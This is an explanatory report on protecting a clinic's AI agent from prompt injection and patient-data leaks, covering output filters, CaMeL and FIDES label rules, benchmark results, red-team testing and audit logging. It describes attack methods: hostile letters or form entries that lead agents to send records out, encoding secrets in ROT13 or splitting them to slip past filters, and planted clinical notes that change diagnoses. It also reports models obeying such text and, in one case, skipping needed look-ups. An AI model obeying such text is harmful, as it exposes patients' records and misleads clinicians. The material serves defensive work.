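A classifier can use the surrounding text to identify personal details. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, is a classifier that an organisation can run on its own computers. It marks eight kinds of information, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers, but none of the eight covers diagnoses or medications. On a standard benchmark it found 98% of the personal details, and 94% of what it marked was correct, or 97% after OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark. If it missed each detail independently 2% of the time, a letter with 20 details would have a 33% chance of keeping at least one (1 − 0.98^20).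 OpenAI recommends human review and separate testing for medical use.

A second model can look for anything its prompt describes. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o mini check incoming pages for instructions to disclose a secret, and it caught all 80 hostile pages in the main test without flagging a clean one. But its prompt named the kinds of attack they were using, so they regard the result as an upper limit. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes a hostile form entry that made a sales agent email customer records to an attacker, even though the workflow included a model-based check meant to stop such attacks.

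The last resort is to ask the user to approve the request. Lan and colleagues doubt that users can judge a request described as, say, a connectivity check, and approving every request would remove much of the benefit of an agent. Confirmation makes more sense for rare requests that the nurse understands, such as sending a summary to a practice outside the clinic. The screen should show the recipient and the exact text, taken from the pending request, not the model's description of it.

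### Rewording and encoding

All the filters that look for data share a weakness, because the attacker can have the agent write the same data differently. Rahman and Kim found the same weakness in GPT-4o's own caution. The model refused all ten kinds of openly worded attack. But when the researchers rewrote one kind so that the secret seemed to be a routine technical field, such as a checksum, GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of trials overall and in every trial of the two most effective versions.

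They then added a filter that searched outgoing requests for the secret, and used the planted text to tell the model to disguise the secret. The second filter in the table first reversed the disguises the researchers had anticipated. These did not include ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet.

| Form of the secret | Leaked with no filter | With exact matching | With decoding first |
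|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text and five anticipated disguises | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Newer models should obey such instructions less often, but when they do obey, they can probably disguise their output in more ways. The filter's task was also easier than a clinic's would be, because it was looking for one fixed string. An HIV diagnosis can appear as a code, a drug name or a remark about the clinic the patient attends.

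Attackers can also split the data across several requests. A pattern filter that checks each request separately would miss a Social Security number sent in three parts. When Lan and colleagues had their agent send a secret in four pieces, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Splitting made the attack less reliable, because the model often failed to complete the longer instructions.

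*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Why the filter must know who will read the answer

Even if a filter could find every piece of health information, however an attacker disguised it, that would not determine what it should block. A medication list is entirely PHI, yet it is the correct answer when the nurse asks for it and a breach if it appears in a reply to another patient.

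Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. The flow has five parts: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the conditions under which it passes. A filter that examines only the text can judge the kind of information and perhaps whom it concerns, but it needs another source for the recipient and the purpose.

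Models judge these flows poorly. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to get it. The models holding the information shared it with recipients who were entitled to it, but also with some who weren't.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an untrusted note could lead models to disclose protected details in tool calls. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic prepared a product offer with access to a made-up customer's age, gender, income and occupation, and the note claimed that the offer required these details. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions put protected details into the tool call. Under the strictest of four privacy instructions, the DeepSeek models disclosed nothing, but the Claude models still disclosed details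 in 8 of 18 sessions. The models were allowed to see the data, so limits on access would not have prevented the disclosures. Dong and colleagues recommend checking each value in a tool call against its purpose and destination before the call runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the agent should make that judgement. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues that fixed filtering rules alone cannot protect privacy, and that an agent must work out how much information the recipient needs. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, want ordinary code to decide instead of the model. The code applies a policy written by an accountable person, checking the requester's role and relationship to the patient before the model receives a document.

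Thornton and colleagues' tests support their caution. They tested six models, in seven configurations, on 214 information flows from court cases about HIPAA. The best configuration judged 87.8% of them correctly, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. They also had the models label clinical documents with who was allowed to read them. When a model repeated the task five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed.

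The two positions fit together better than they first appear. Code can decide whether a recipient may have a patient's information at all, and a model can then choose how much of it to put in the answer. For the clinic agent, the first decision could follow a simple rule:

release the answer only if, for every record *d* the agent read, the policy allows recipient *r* to see *d* for purpose *u*

The clinic's software records which charts it fetched, who is logged in and which task the nurse started. It can apply the rule without analyzing the text of the answer, so rewording or encoding the text doesn't get around the rule. If the agent has read one patient's chart and drafts a portal message to another, the software holds the message back.

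The rule is sometimes too strict. If the agent had already opened another patient's chart, the rule would block even a message that says only that the clinic closes at five. Starting a new session for each patient would prevent most such cases. The rule also can't correct an error in the policy or help when the software doesn't know the real recipient, as with a web address that leads to an attacker's log. Thornton and colleagues assumed that everyone involved was acting in good faith.

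### How many alarms are real

A clinic may still want a content filter as an extra check. Its value depends on how rare leaks are, which the filter's advertised accuracy does not show. Let *A* be the number of answers a day, *L* the number that leak, *d* the share of leaks the filter detects and *f* the share of harmless answers it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are real = L × d / (L × d + (A − L) × f)

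Suppose a hospital group produces 10,000 answers a day, five of which leak data, and its filter detects 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 5 | 4.95 |
| Harmless | 9,995 | 99.95 |
| Total | 10,000 | 104.9 |

Only 4.95 of 104.9 alarms are real, or about 1 in 21. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take more than five hours a day. If the filter blocked answers automatically, about 100 correct ones a day would not reach the staff who asked for them. If only one answer in 20,000 leaked, about 1 alarm in 200 would be real.

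Reducing false alarms helps most. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one alarm in three would be real. The hospital could instead send every alarm to a second filter. If that filter were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 83% of the alarms that passed both would be real. Two models that read the same text will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the actual improvement would be smaller.

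The 99% detection rate is also unlikely to hold against someone trying to avoid the filter. If detection fell to 50%, the hospital would get about 102 alarms a day instead of 105. Its staff would see almost no change in their workload while half the leaks got past the filter.

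## Keeping untrusted text from choosing what the agent does

An output filter has to recognise a leak after a hostile letter has fooled the model. Other designs assume that letters will sometimes fool the model, so they leave it little to decide. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the principle behind these designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. An agent built this way is less flexible and cannot carry out every task a user might think of.

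### Fixing the plan before opening a document

In the simplest design, the agent settles on all its tool calls before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then runs those calls and no others. For the clinic agent, the plan could be:

1. Fetch the referral letter that the nurse selected.
2. Fetch the same patient's current medications.
3. Have a model without tools summarise both.
4. Show the summary on the nurse's screen.

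If the letter contains an instruction to look up another patient's medications, the model in step 3 may produce a request for them, but the software ignores it because the plan contains no such call. Because the task never varies, a programmer can write the four steps once and attach them to a button, so the clinic doesn't need a model to write the plan.

A fixed plan controls which tools run, but not all the data passed to them. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant plans to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a second recipient, but it can change the content of the email. The clinic would have a worse problem if its plan also searched an outside website for the condition named in the letter. The letter could lead the model to give the patient's name and medications as the "condition", and the search would then send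 them to that website.

### One model plans and another reads

When nurses ask varied questions, a model has to write the plan. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. A second model, the reader, processes that text and has no tools. When the reader produces a summary, ordinary software stores it under a name such as `summary1`. The planner can then have the software display `summary1` without receiving its contents.

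This split could also keep records away from an outside AI company. Willison (2025) notes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the reader can be a smaller model on the user's own computer, while the company that hosts the planner receives only the request. A clinic would still have to monitor what its nurses type, since a request can name a patient and a diagnosis.

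Researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the split. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The reader is supposed to extract that address, but hostile text in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The planner never sees the hostile text and the plan runs as written, but the document goes to the attacker. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains more generally that separating the models stops hostile text from changing which calls run and in what order, but not from changing the values that pass through them.

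### CaMeL attaches tags to each value

The DeepMind team's own system, CaMeL, deals with this flaw by recording where every value came from. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For the clinic agent, the program might be:

```
letter  = get_letter(patient)
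meds    = get_medications(patient)
summary = reader("Summarise the referral", letter, meds)
show(nurse, summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It tags each value with its sources and with who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The summary inherits the tags of the letter and the medication list because the reader produced it from both. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the tool's name, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

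The tags stay attached to data even when it is disguised in the ways that defeated Rahman and Kim's output filters. For example, if the reader scrambles a medication list, the scrambled version still carries the list's tags.

### FIDES lets the planner work step by step

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but doesn't require a complete plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a planner that chooses one call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. When a model produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the software sets

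integrity(z) = T only if x and y are both T

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The symbol ∩ means "people in both sets". If all clinic staff may read a letter but only two doctors may read a laboratory result, only those two may read a summary of both.

Code checks the labels before each call, using two basic rules:

- An action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and its inputs, came from trusted data.
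- A call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is in the data's set of readers.

A developer can apply either rule or both, and can loosen the first so that only some inputs have to be trusted. For example, an email tool might require a trusted recipient but accept a message body that draws on a web page.

An ordinary agent would soon break the first rule, because all its decisions after reading one letter would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing any result that would lower the planner's integrity label in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, send a reader model a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the planner's later decisions untrusted.

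FIDES can also restrict the form of the reader's answer, such as to yes or no. Such an answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it but not on free text from the same letter.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack messaging. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on it with and without the rules. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and, from a separate test, the number of successful attacks. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers decided the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

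| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack on both agents, so FIDES's hidden variables mainly helped the agent finish more tasks under the rules. Across the four settings, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with rules and 50% for FIDES with rules. With a better planner, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

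The zeros show only that the rules work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so they had advance knowledge of where the hostile text would be, which a clinic does not have.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool that the task's plan would never contain, so the plan alone generally stops it. In the other 47, the attack could succeed through calls already in the plan. With the policies off, 138 of 141 such attempts succeeded against one model.

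Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot help much when the user asks the agent to follow a document's instructions. Garby and colleagues also used the proof checker Lean to prove that Randori's labels prevent forbidden information flows, apart from exceptions stated explicitly in a program.

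### The clinic agent under a label rule

The clinic could give everything from its record system the label "patient record". Such a value may go to the nurse's screen and may not enter a web address. In the notation above, the software would

show v to the nurse only if nurse ∈ readers(v)

open address a only if readers(a) = everyone

where ∈ means "is a member of". The table applies the rule to a version of the agent that can open web pages.

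| What a fooled model attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Open an address that ends with the patient's medications | Blocked |
| Open an address that contains the same list in scrambled form | Blocked, because the scrambled text inherits the label |
| Open an address that the letter supplied | Blocked, because the letter is part of the record |
| Put an outside image address in the summary | Blocked only if the software also checks addresses inside answers |
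| Show the nurse a summary with an invented allergy | Allowed |
| Show the nurse a summary without apixaban | Allowed |

The agent can still open a guideline page if a programmer stored its address in advance. It can also open an address that the planner composed from the nurse's request, which could leak patient information. FIDES treats user messages as trusted and public by default, so if the nurse typed the patient's name and diagnosis, FIDES would allow both in a web address. The clinic should label the nurse's requests "patient record" as well.

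The choice of page can still leak information, for example if the plan opens one public guideline for patients with HIV and another for patients without it. Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values set in steps that depend on such a condition. But Garby and colleagues point out that when a condition is false, the software skips the step that would have changed a value, so the value is never tagged and can reveal that the condition was false. A clinic can avoid the problem by having the plan make all its web requests before it opens the record.

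Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT could check such a plan before any tool runs. It turns the program into a map of every path the program could take, then tests a rule on that map, such as

AG(open_page ⇒ ¬address_from_record)

*AG* means "at every point on every path", and the rest means that whenever the plan opens a page, the address does not come from the record. If the plan fails the check, CaMeLoT returns the path that broke the rule to the planner, which can try again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

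*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves for one such design that an attacker who sees refused requests in full can learn private data from them, but that seeing only the name of the refused tool is harmless. A clinic that sends its security logs to an outside company should therefore leave out the addresses in blocked requests.

The last two rows of the table show the rule's main limitation for a read-only agent. The rule doesn't stop a summary with an invented allergy, because the summary has the right label and goes to someone entitled to read it. The labels record where text came from and who may see it, not whether it is true. The clinic could require that only trusted data reach the screen, but every summary of an outside letter contains untrusted data, so this would prevent the agent from doing its job at all.

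### A test on medical reports

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested a redesign of this general kind on software that writes hospital reports, including reports on Covid-19 patients. It follows a framework called TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), from the research company Gartner. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and users could alter parts of its prompt on their own computers. The redesign has these controls:

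- Separate agents choose the steps, find the patient, compare X-rays and write the report, and each receives only the data its job requires.
- A list on the server states which tools each agent may call, and the software blocks all others.
- The server builds the prompts, so users cannot alter them on the way.
- Each agent handles one call and keeps no conversation afterwards.
- A detector compares the incoming request with known injection phrases.

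Kearns generated 800 reports from synthetic patient data and ran 500 attacks, using five small or inexpensive models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The table covers the 400 attacks that used retrieved X-ray records or free-text fields, 200 against each design. The remaining 100 altered the request on the user's computer. They succeeded 59% of the time against the original design, and the redesign removed that route.

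| Attacker's goal | Attacks per design | Success, original | Success, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis, through free-text fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Seven attacks on the original design revealed a patient's record, but none did on the redesign. In six tool attacks, the model still attempted the forbidden call and the list blocked it. False clinical notes, however, worked almost as well as before. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the Covid-19 result. Two notes that read like a physician's instructions worked on every model under both designs.

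The original design was unusually weak, so a clinic that already builds its prompts on a server would see a smaller improvement. Kearns also tested all the controls together, so the cause is unclear for at least 31 of the 43 attacks that stopped working. According to the logs, the tool list stopped six and the detector at most six. Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the controls in place, although reports took longer to produce.

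Kearns proposes inserting values from trusted software into the report after the model has finished writing, so that a diagnostic program's result would overwrite whatever result the model wrote. Kearns did not test this, but the clinic agent's software could treat the medication list the same way, copying it straight from the clinic's database.

### Checking the medical claims themselves

The October 2026 defence by Sakib and colleagues targets the false clinical notes that tool restrictions miss. They designed it for teams of medical agents, in which several models discuss a case and agree on an answer. Discussion alone gave no reliable protection. On exam questions from the MedQA collection, attacks succeeded against a team of Llama models 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for a single Llama model. Every agent had read the same planted passage, so there was often no agent left to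 disagree.

The defence begins after the team has given its answer:

1. A small model sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A second model checks whether any judgement supports the team's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the second model compares each judgement with the findings alone.
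4. The software removes the judgements that the findings do not support, and the team decides again.

Sorting the sentences first keeps a planted claim from being used as evidence for itself. On 591 MedQA questions, the defence cut attack success to between 4% and 7%, compared with 10% to 24% for the best existing defence. Accuracy without an attack fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The defence helped less with written recommendations based on poisoned documents, where one team's rate of harmful answers fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

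Attackers who adapted succeeded much more often. When an attacker could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the team's answers, 27% to 35% of attacks succeeded, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence. The defence relies on a model's judgements, so it can't give the kind of guarantee that a label rule gives.

The defence also removes some true statements. When the researchers added a correct expert note to the MedQA questions, one team's accuracy rose from 89% to 98%, but the defence brought it down to 93%. The losses fell mostly on questions the model could not answer alone, where a specialist's opinion would help most. For the clinic agent, deleting a cardiologist's recommendation from a referral letter would itself be an omission. Marking the unsupported sentence and letting the nurse see it would be safer. The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records, but those were short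 exam cases, and a real chart would cost more.

### Does the agent become too limited?

The drop from 84% to 50% of tasks in the FIDES experiment is the most obvious objection to label rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a group that includes several of FIDES's designers, reply that the comparison is unfair. In practice, a person could approve a call that a rule would otherwise refuse. They propose measuring

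TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

Earlier experiments compared a protected agent's successes at *k* = 0 with an unprotected agent's at unlimited *k*. Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner receives the labels and rules and can take them into account. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

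A read-only clinic agent should lose less than these benchmarks suggest, because many of the blocked tasks involved payments or messages. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers, advises against using FIDES when an agent's worst failure would be "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That advice fits the clinic agent on a closed network, where a fixed plan would be enough, but not a version with web access.

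### Labels for old record systems

Old record systems rarely store the labels these designs need. Microsoft's release treats a tool with no label as trusted and public, so a clinic that forgot to label its medication tool would let the agent put medication lists into web addresses. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

Costa and colleagues answer that software can infer many labels from context or assign defaults. Confidentiality labels are easy to assign because the clinic can label everything from the record system as patient data without examining each chart. Trust labels are harder because a doctor's note may contain text pasted from an outside letter. The safe choice is to treat all free text as untrusted. This restricts a summarising agent little, since the reader can still process the notes.

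### When the letter has to decide the next step

A cardiologist's letter may ask the clinic to compare a new heart scan with an old one that a fixed plan would not have fetched. FIDES can handle this by restricting the reader's answer to "laboratory results", "imaging", "medications" or "nothing more". The planner then fetches the chosen kind of data, if any, for the same patient. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so at this step a hostile letter can at worst make the agent fetch something unnecessary.

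This works only if a developer can list the options in advance. In Costa and colleagues' classification, the next step depended on retrieved data in 5% of the office tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks. A nurse who told the agent to follow whatever instructions are in the letter would create the same problem as the payment task that Randori could not handle.

### Too many approvals

CaMeL's designers concede, in a passage that Willison quotes, that someone has to write and maintain the policies and that users may tire of approving exceptions. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of approval requests by letting the user approve a document instead of each action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten.

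This saving is dangerous for the clinic because a nurse who vouches for a referral letter also vouches for the line in faint type, which the planner then treats as trusted. Both successful attacks on Randori depended on an exception of this kind. The clinic agent needs few exceptions, so its software can block any web address that contains patient data, with no override button. A nurse who needs a guideline can open it in a browser.

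## Testing the agent before use and watching it afterwards

A rule that blocks any web address containing patient data protects the clinic only if the software applies it to every request. The clinic can check this by attacking its own agent before the agent reads any real letters. Published attack success rates help in choosing a model, but they were measured with other tools, prompts and records. Goh and colleagues advise health systems to test on cases typical of their own departments and to start with a clearly limited task, such as summarising one referral letter.

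### Building a clinic of invented patients

The test needs a copy of the clinic's system with the same tools, prompts and permissions but no real patients, so that a successful attack harms nobody. Lee and colleagues generated their patients with Synthea, an open-source simulator that produces whole medical histories. They replaced values in those records with canaries, which are made-up identifiers in the same format, and recorded which patient each canary belonged to.

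The clinic should give every patient and every field a different canary, so that if one turns up in the wrong place, the tester knows which record and field it came from. Some canaries should be clinical, such as a rare drug, because a search for names and numbers would miss a leaked diagnosis. None should belong to a real person. Lee and colleagues invented Social Security numbers in ranges that the government can issue, so those numbers could belong to real people. Their invented email addresses were safer because they used an ending reserved for addresses that don't exist.

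Next, the tester plants hostile text in every source the agent reads: portal messages, letters, images, imported notes, reference documents, web pages and tool descriptions. Each passage should contain a different address on a web server that the clinic controls, which stands in for the attacker's site. If the server receives a request for one of these addresses, the tester can tell which passage caused it.

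The instructions planted in a test should ask for something close to the agent's normal work, because an agent that would refuse to delete a database might still fetch one more medication list. Dziemian and colleagues designed the harmful actions in Gray Swan's competition to be close to the agents' normal work.

The competition's organisers have published their testing software, which a clinic can use with its own attacks. They have also published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but failed on every closed commercial model they tried. A clinic would learn almost nothing by running only those 95 against a commercial model, because the model would probably resist them all.

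During each trial, ordinary software records the model's full input, every tool call (including blocked ones), every outgoing request and the final answer. The software also has to record what the nurse's browser requests while displaying the answer, or the test will miss leaks through images.

### Scoring four outcomes separately

| Outcome | Count the trial if | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying | The agent attempts what the planted text asked, even if a control blocks it | Tool calls, blocked requests and answers |
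| Unneeded access | The agent opens a record or field that is not on a list the tester wrote beforehand | Tool calls |
| Leakage | Patient data reaches the test server or a reader with no right to it | Outgoing requests, server log and answers |
| Altered content | The summary omits, changes or invents an important fact | The answer, compared with a key for that patient |

Suppose a planted line tells the agent to open a second patient's chart and send the medications to the test server. The agent fetches them, but the allow-list blocks the web request. The trial counts as obeying and as unneeded access, but not as leakage. A tester who recorded only leaks would pass the agent and miss that the allow-list was the second patient's only protection. Nobody would notice the problem until someone added a site to the list.

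Checking only the agent's answer would also miss silent access, in which the agent reads data it doesn't need and never mentions it. Searching for canaries finds leaks that copy them exactly but can miss paraphrased or scrambled versions, so testers should count any request to the test server as a leak if they can't explain its content.

Testing whether a planted line has altered a summary requires a comparison, because models also leave things out when nobody has attacked them. The tester can run the same letter many times with and without the line. If apixaban is missing from 12 of 100 summaries with the line and 3 of 100 without it, the line raised the omission rate by about nine percentage points.

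### Letting the attacker revise

A test that stops after the first round measures only how well the agent resists the tester's first ideas. After each failed attack, the tester should see what the agent did and which control blocked the attack, then rewrite the injected text and try again, up to a limit set in advance.

Participants in Gray Swan's competition could watch the agent respond before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 67,634 submissions, about one for every four attempts, so the success rate of 3.2% per attempt was equivalent to 12.8% per submission. A clinic that reads a supplier's test report should therefore ask whether the success rate was calculated per attempt, per submission or on some other basis.

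The tester also needs to know what the controls cost and whether they did anything. That takes four runs:

| | Controls off | Controls on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | How well the agent works without limits | How much useful work the controls prevent |
| Hostile letters | Whether the attacks work at all | Whether the controls stop them |

The hostile letters test the controls only if some of them succeed when the controls are off. The ordinary letters should include tasks that need restricted data, because Claude Opus 4.8 skipped some necessary look-ups when its prompt discouraged them.

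### What a clean result proves

Suppose none of the hostile letters succeeds. If each trial has the same chance *p* of success and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
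| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds in 300 trials, we can rule out success rates much above 1%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a successful attack. Neither result shows that the rate is zero. An agent that obeyed one hostile letter in 200 would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. A single successful attack in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%.

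The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who wants a particular patient's HIV status will not pick a letter at random from the tester's collection. The tester also cannot count attempts from the revision stage in *n*, because each one depends on what the tester learned from the last. That stage produces a different kind of result, such as "a skilled tester found no working attack in three days".

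### Why the trials are rarely independent

To reach 300 trials, a tester might write 30 letters and run each of them ten times. If the agent treats a given letter much the same way each time, the repeats add little. A standard correction for this is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per letter and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same letter. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 5.3%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 30, and the bound is 9.5%. A tester who has seen no successes can't estimate *ρ*, because every run had the same result. The cautious choice is to count letters instead of runs.

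Even 30 different letters may all rely on the same idea. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro checked its own calls and allowed 12 unnecessary ones. All 12 came from requests in which the user told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, which was one of five framings the researchers used. Without that framing, the same check would have allowed no unnecessary calls.

The strength of the evidence also depends on who writes the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced the competition's results. Three hundred attempts by the clinic's IT manager are weaker evidence than 300 spread among several experienced attackers, although the formula gives both the same bound.

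### When to repeat the test

A test result applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions that was tested. A new model may follow injected instructions that the old one ignored. A new tool may open an outbound channel, and an edit to the prompt may weaken an instruction that stopped some attacks. The clinic therefore cannot combine trials of the old and new versions to reach 3,000.

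If the supplier allows it, the clinic should fix the model version so that it changes only when the clinic chooses. Running a short set of earlier attacks after every small change will catch obvious mistakes. A new model or tool needs the full procedure, including the revision stage.

Attacks change even if the agent stays the same, so a clinic could reasonably repeat its own test every quarter, which is how often Gray Swan's organisers aim to update their benchmark.

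### What to log once the agent is in use

After launch, nobody knows in advance which letters are hostile, so the clinic depends on its logs. Lee and colleagues recommend that hospitals' access logs record an agent's tool calls together with their purpose and task. For the clinic agent, one entry could contain the following:

| Field | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and result | Medication look-up, allowed | Shows what the agent did or tried to do |
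| Patient | The patient number in the request | Reveals charts outside the task |
| Purpose | "Summarise letter", started by a named nurse | Gives something to compare the call with |
| Preceding documents | The letters and notes already in the model's input | Points to possible sources of a hostile instruction |
| Destination | The clinic's record server, or a website's full address | Shows where data may have gone |
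| Versions | Model, prompt and tool versions | Lets the clinic repeat the event in its test system |

Ordinary code should write these log entries and take the purpose from the button the nurse pressed, because a model that has read a hostile letter might record a false one. The field for preceding documents has to list every document the agent has read so far in the session, since a planted instruction can take effect several steps later. The log will contain patient data and needs the same protection as the records.

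A case that didn't involve an AI agent shows the value of recording why patient records are requested. In January 2026, the record-software company Epic warned Michigan Medicine about unusual requests for patient records from outside companies. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic flags improper access to Michigan Medicine patient records* reports that the hospital could find no treatment-related reason for some of the requests. The hospital notified about 551 patients, according to Masson's *Michigan Medicine notifies patients of unauthorized access to patients’ medical information*.

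Several signs in the clinic agent's log should lead to a review:

- The agent opens, or tries to open, a second patient's chart during a one-patient task.
- It requests an unfamiliar site, or an address that contains a long meaningless string.
- It visits many pages in a short time, or the same few pages repeatedly.
- It searches for patients by diagnosis when the nurse asked for a summary.
- Unusual calls or blank answers follow the same letter in different sessions.

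Some of these have innocent explanations. For example, the clinic may have registered the same patient twice, creating the second chart. But the rule for a one-patient task is simple enough that software can check every call against it, with far fewer false alarms than a filter that looks for health data in answers.

### Epic's missing audit entries

A log can also be incomplete. Epic tested its own software with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model used for security work, to see how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records. PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* reports that in certain configurations of MyChart, Epic's patient portal, someone could view records without the access appearing in an audit trail. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) notes that the test did not establish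 whether an intruder could also change records.

Epic did not report any real attack or leak, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). This is only limited reassurance, because searching a log cannot reveal an intrusion that the log never recorded. SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Epic has not disclosed the exact nature of the flaws. A clinic that uses MyChart therefore has to ask Epic whether the clinic's own configuration was affected.

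A clinic can test its audit trail with one invented patient. A tester opens that patient's chart by every available route, including the agent, the staff screen, the portal and any connected app, and writes down the time of each view. The views that the system failed to record are

unlogged = V \ A

where *V* is the set of views the tester made and *A* the set in the audit trail. The clinic should repeat this after each change to the record system.

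Once the agent is running, software can compare its log with the record server's audit trail every day. If a read appears only in the agent's log, the audit trail has a gap. If a read appears only in the audit trail, someone may have used the agent's credential, possibly stolen, without going through the agent's software.

### Responding to a suspected leak

Suppose the log shows that the agent opened a second patient's chart and then requested an unknown website. The clinic should act in this order:

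1. Cut the connection. Block the agent's account on the record server and turn off its web tool. Closing the chat window is not enough, because an access token may keep working until it expires.
2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the conversation, the tool calls, the network logs and the audit trail, and ask the AI company and other suppliers to keep theirs. Suppliers may delete logs on a schedule.
3. List which records the agent read and which data left.
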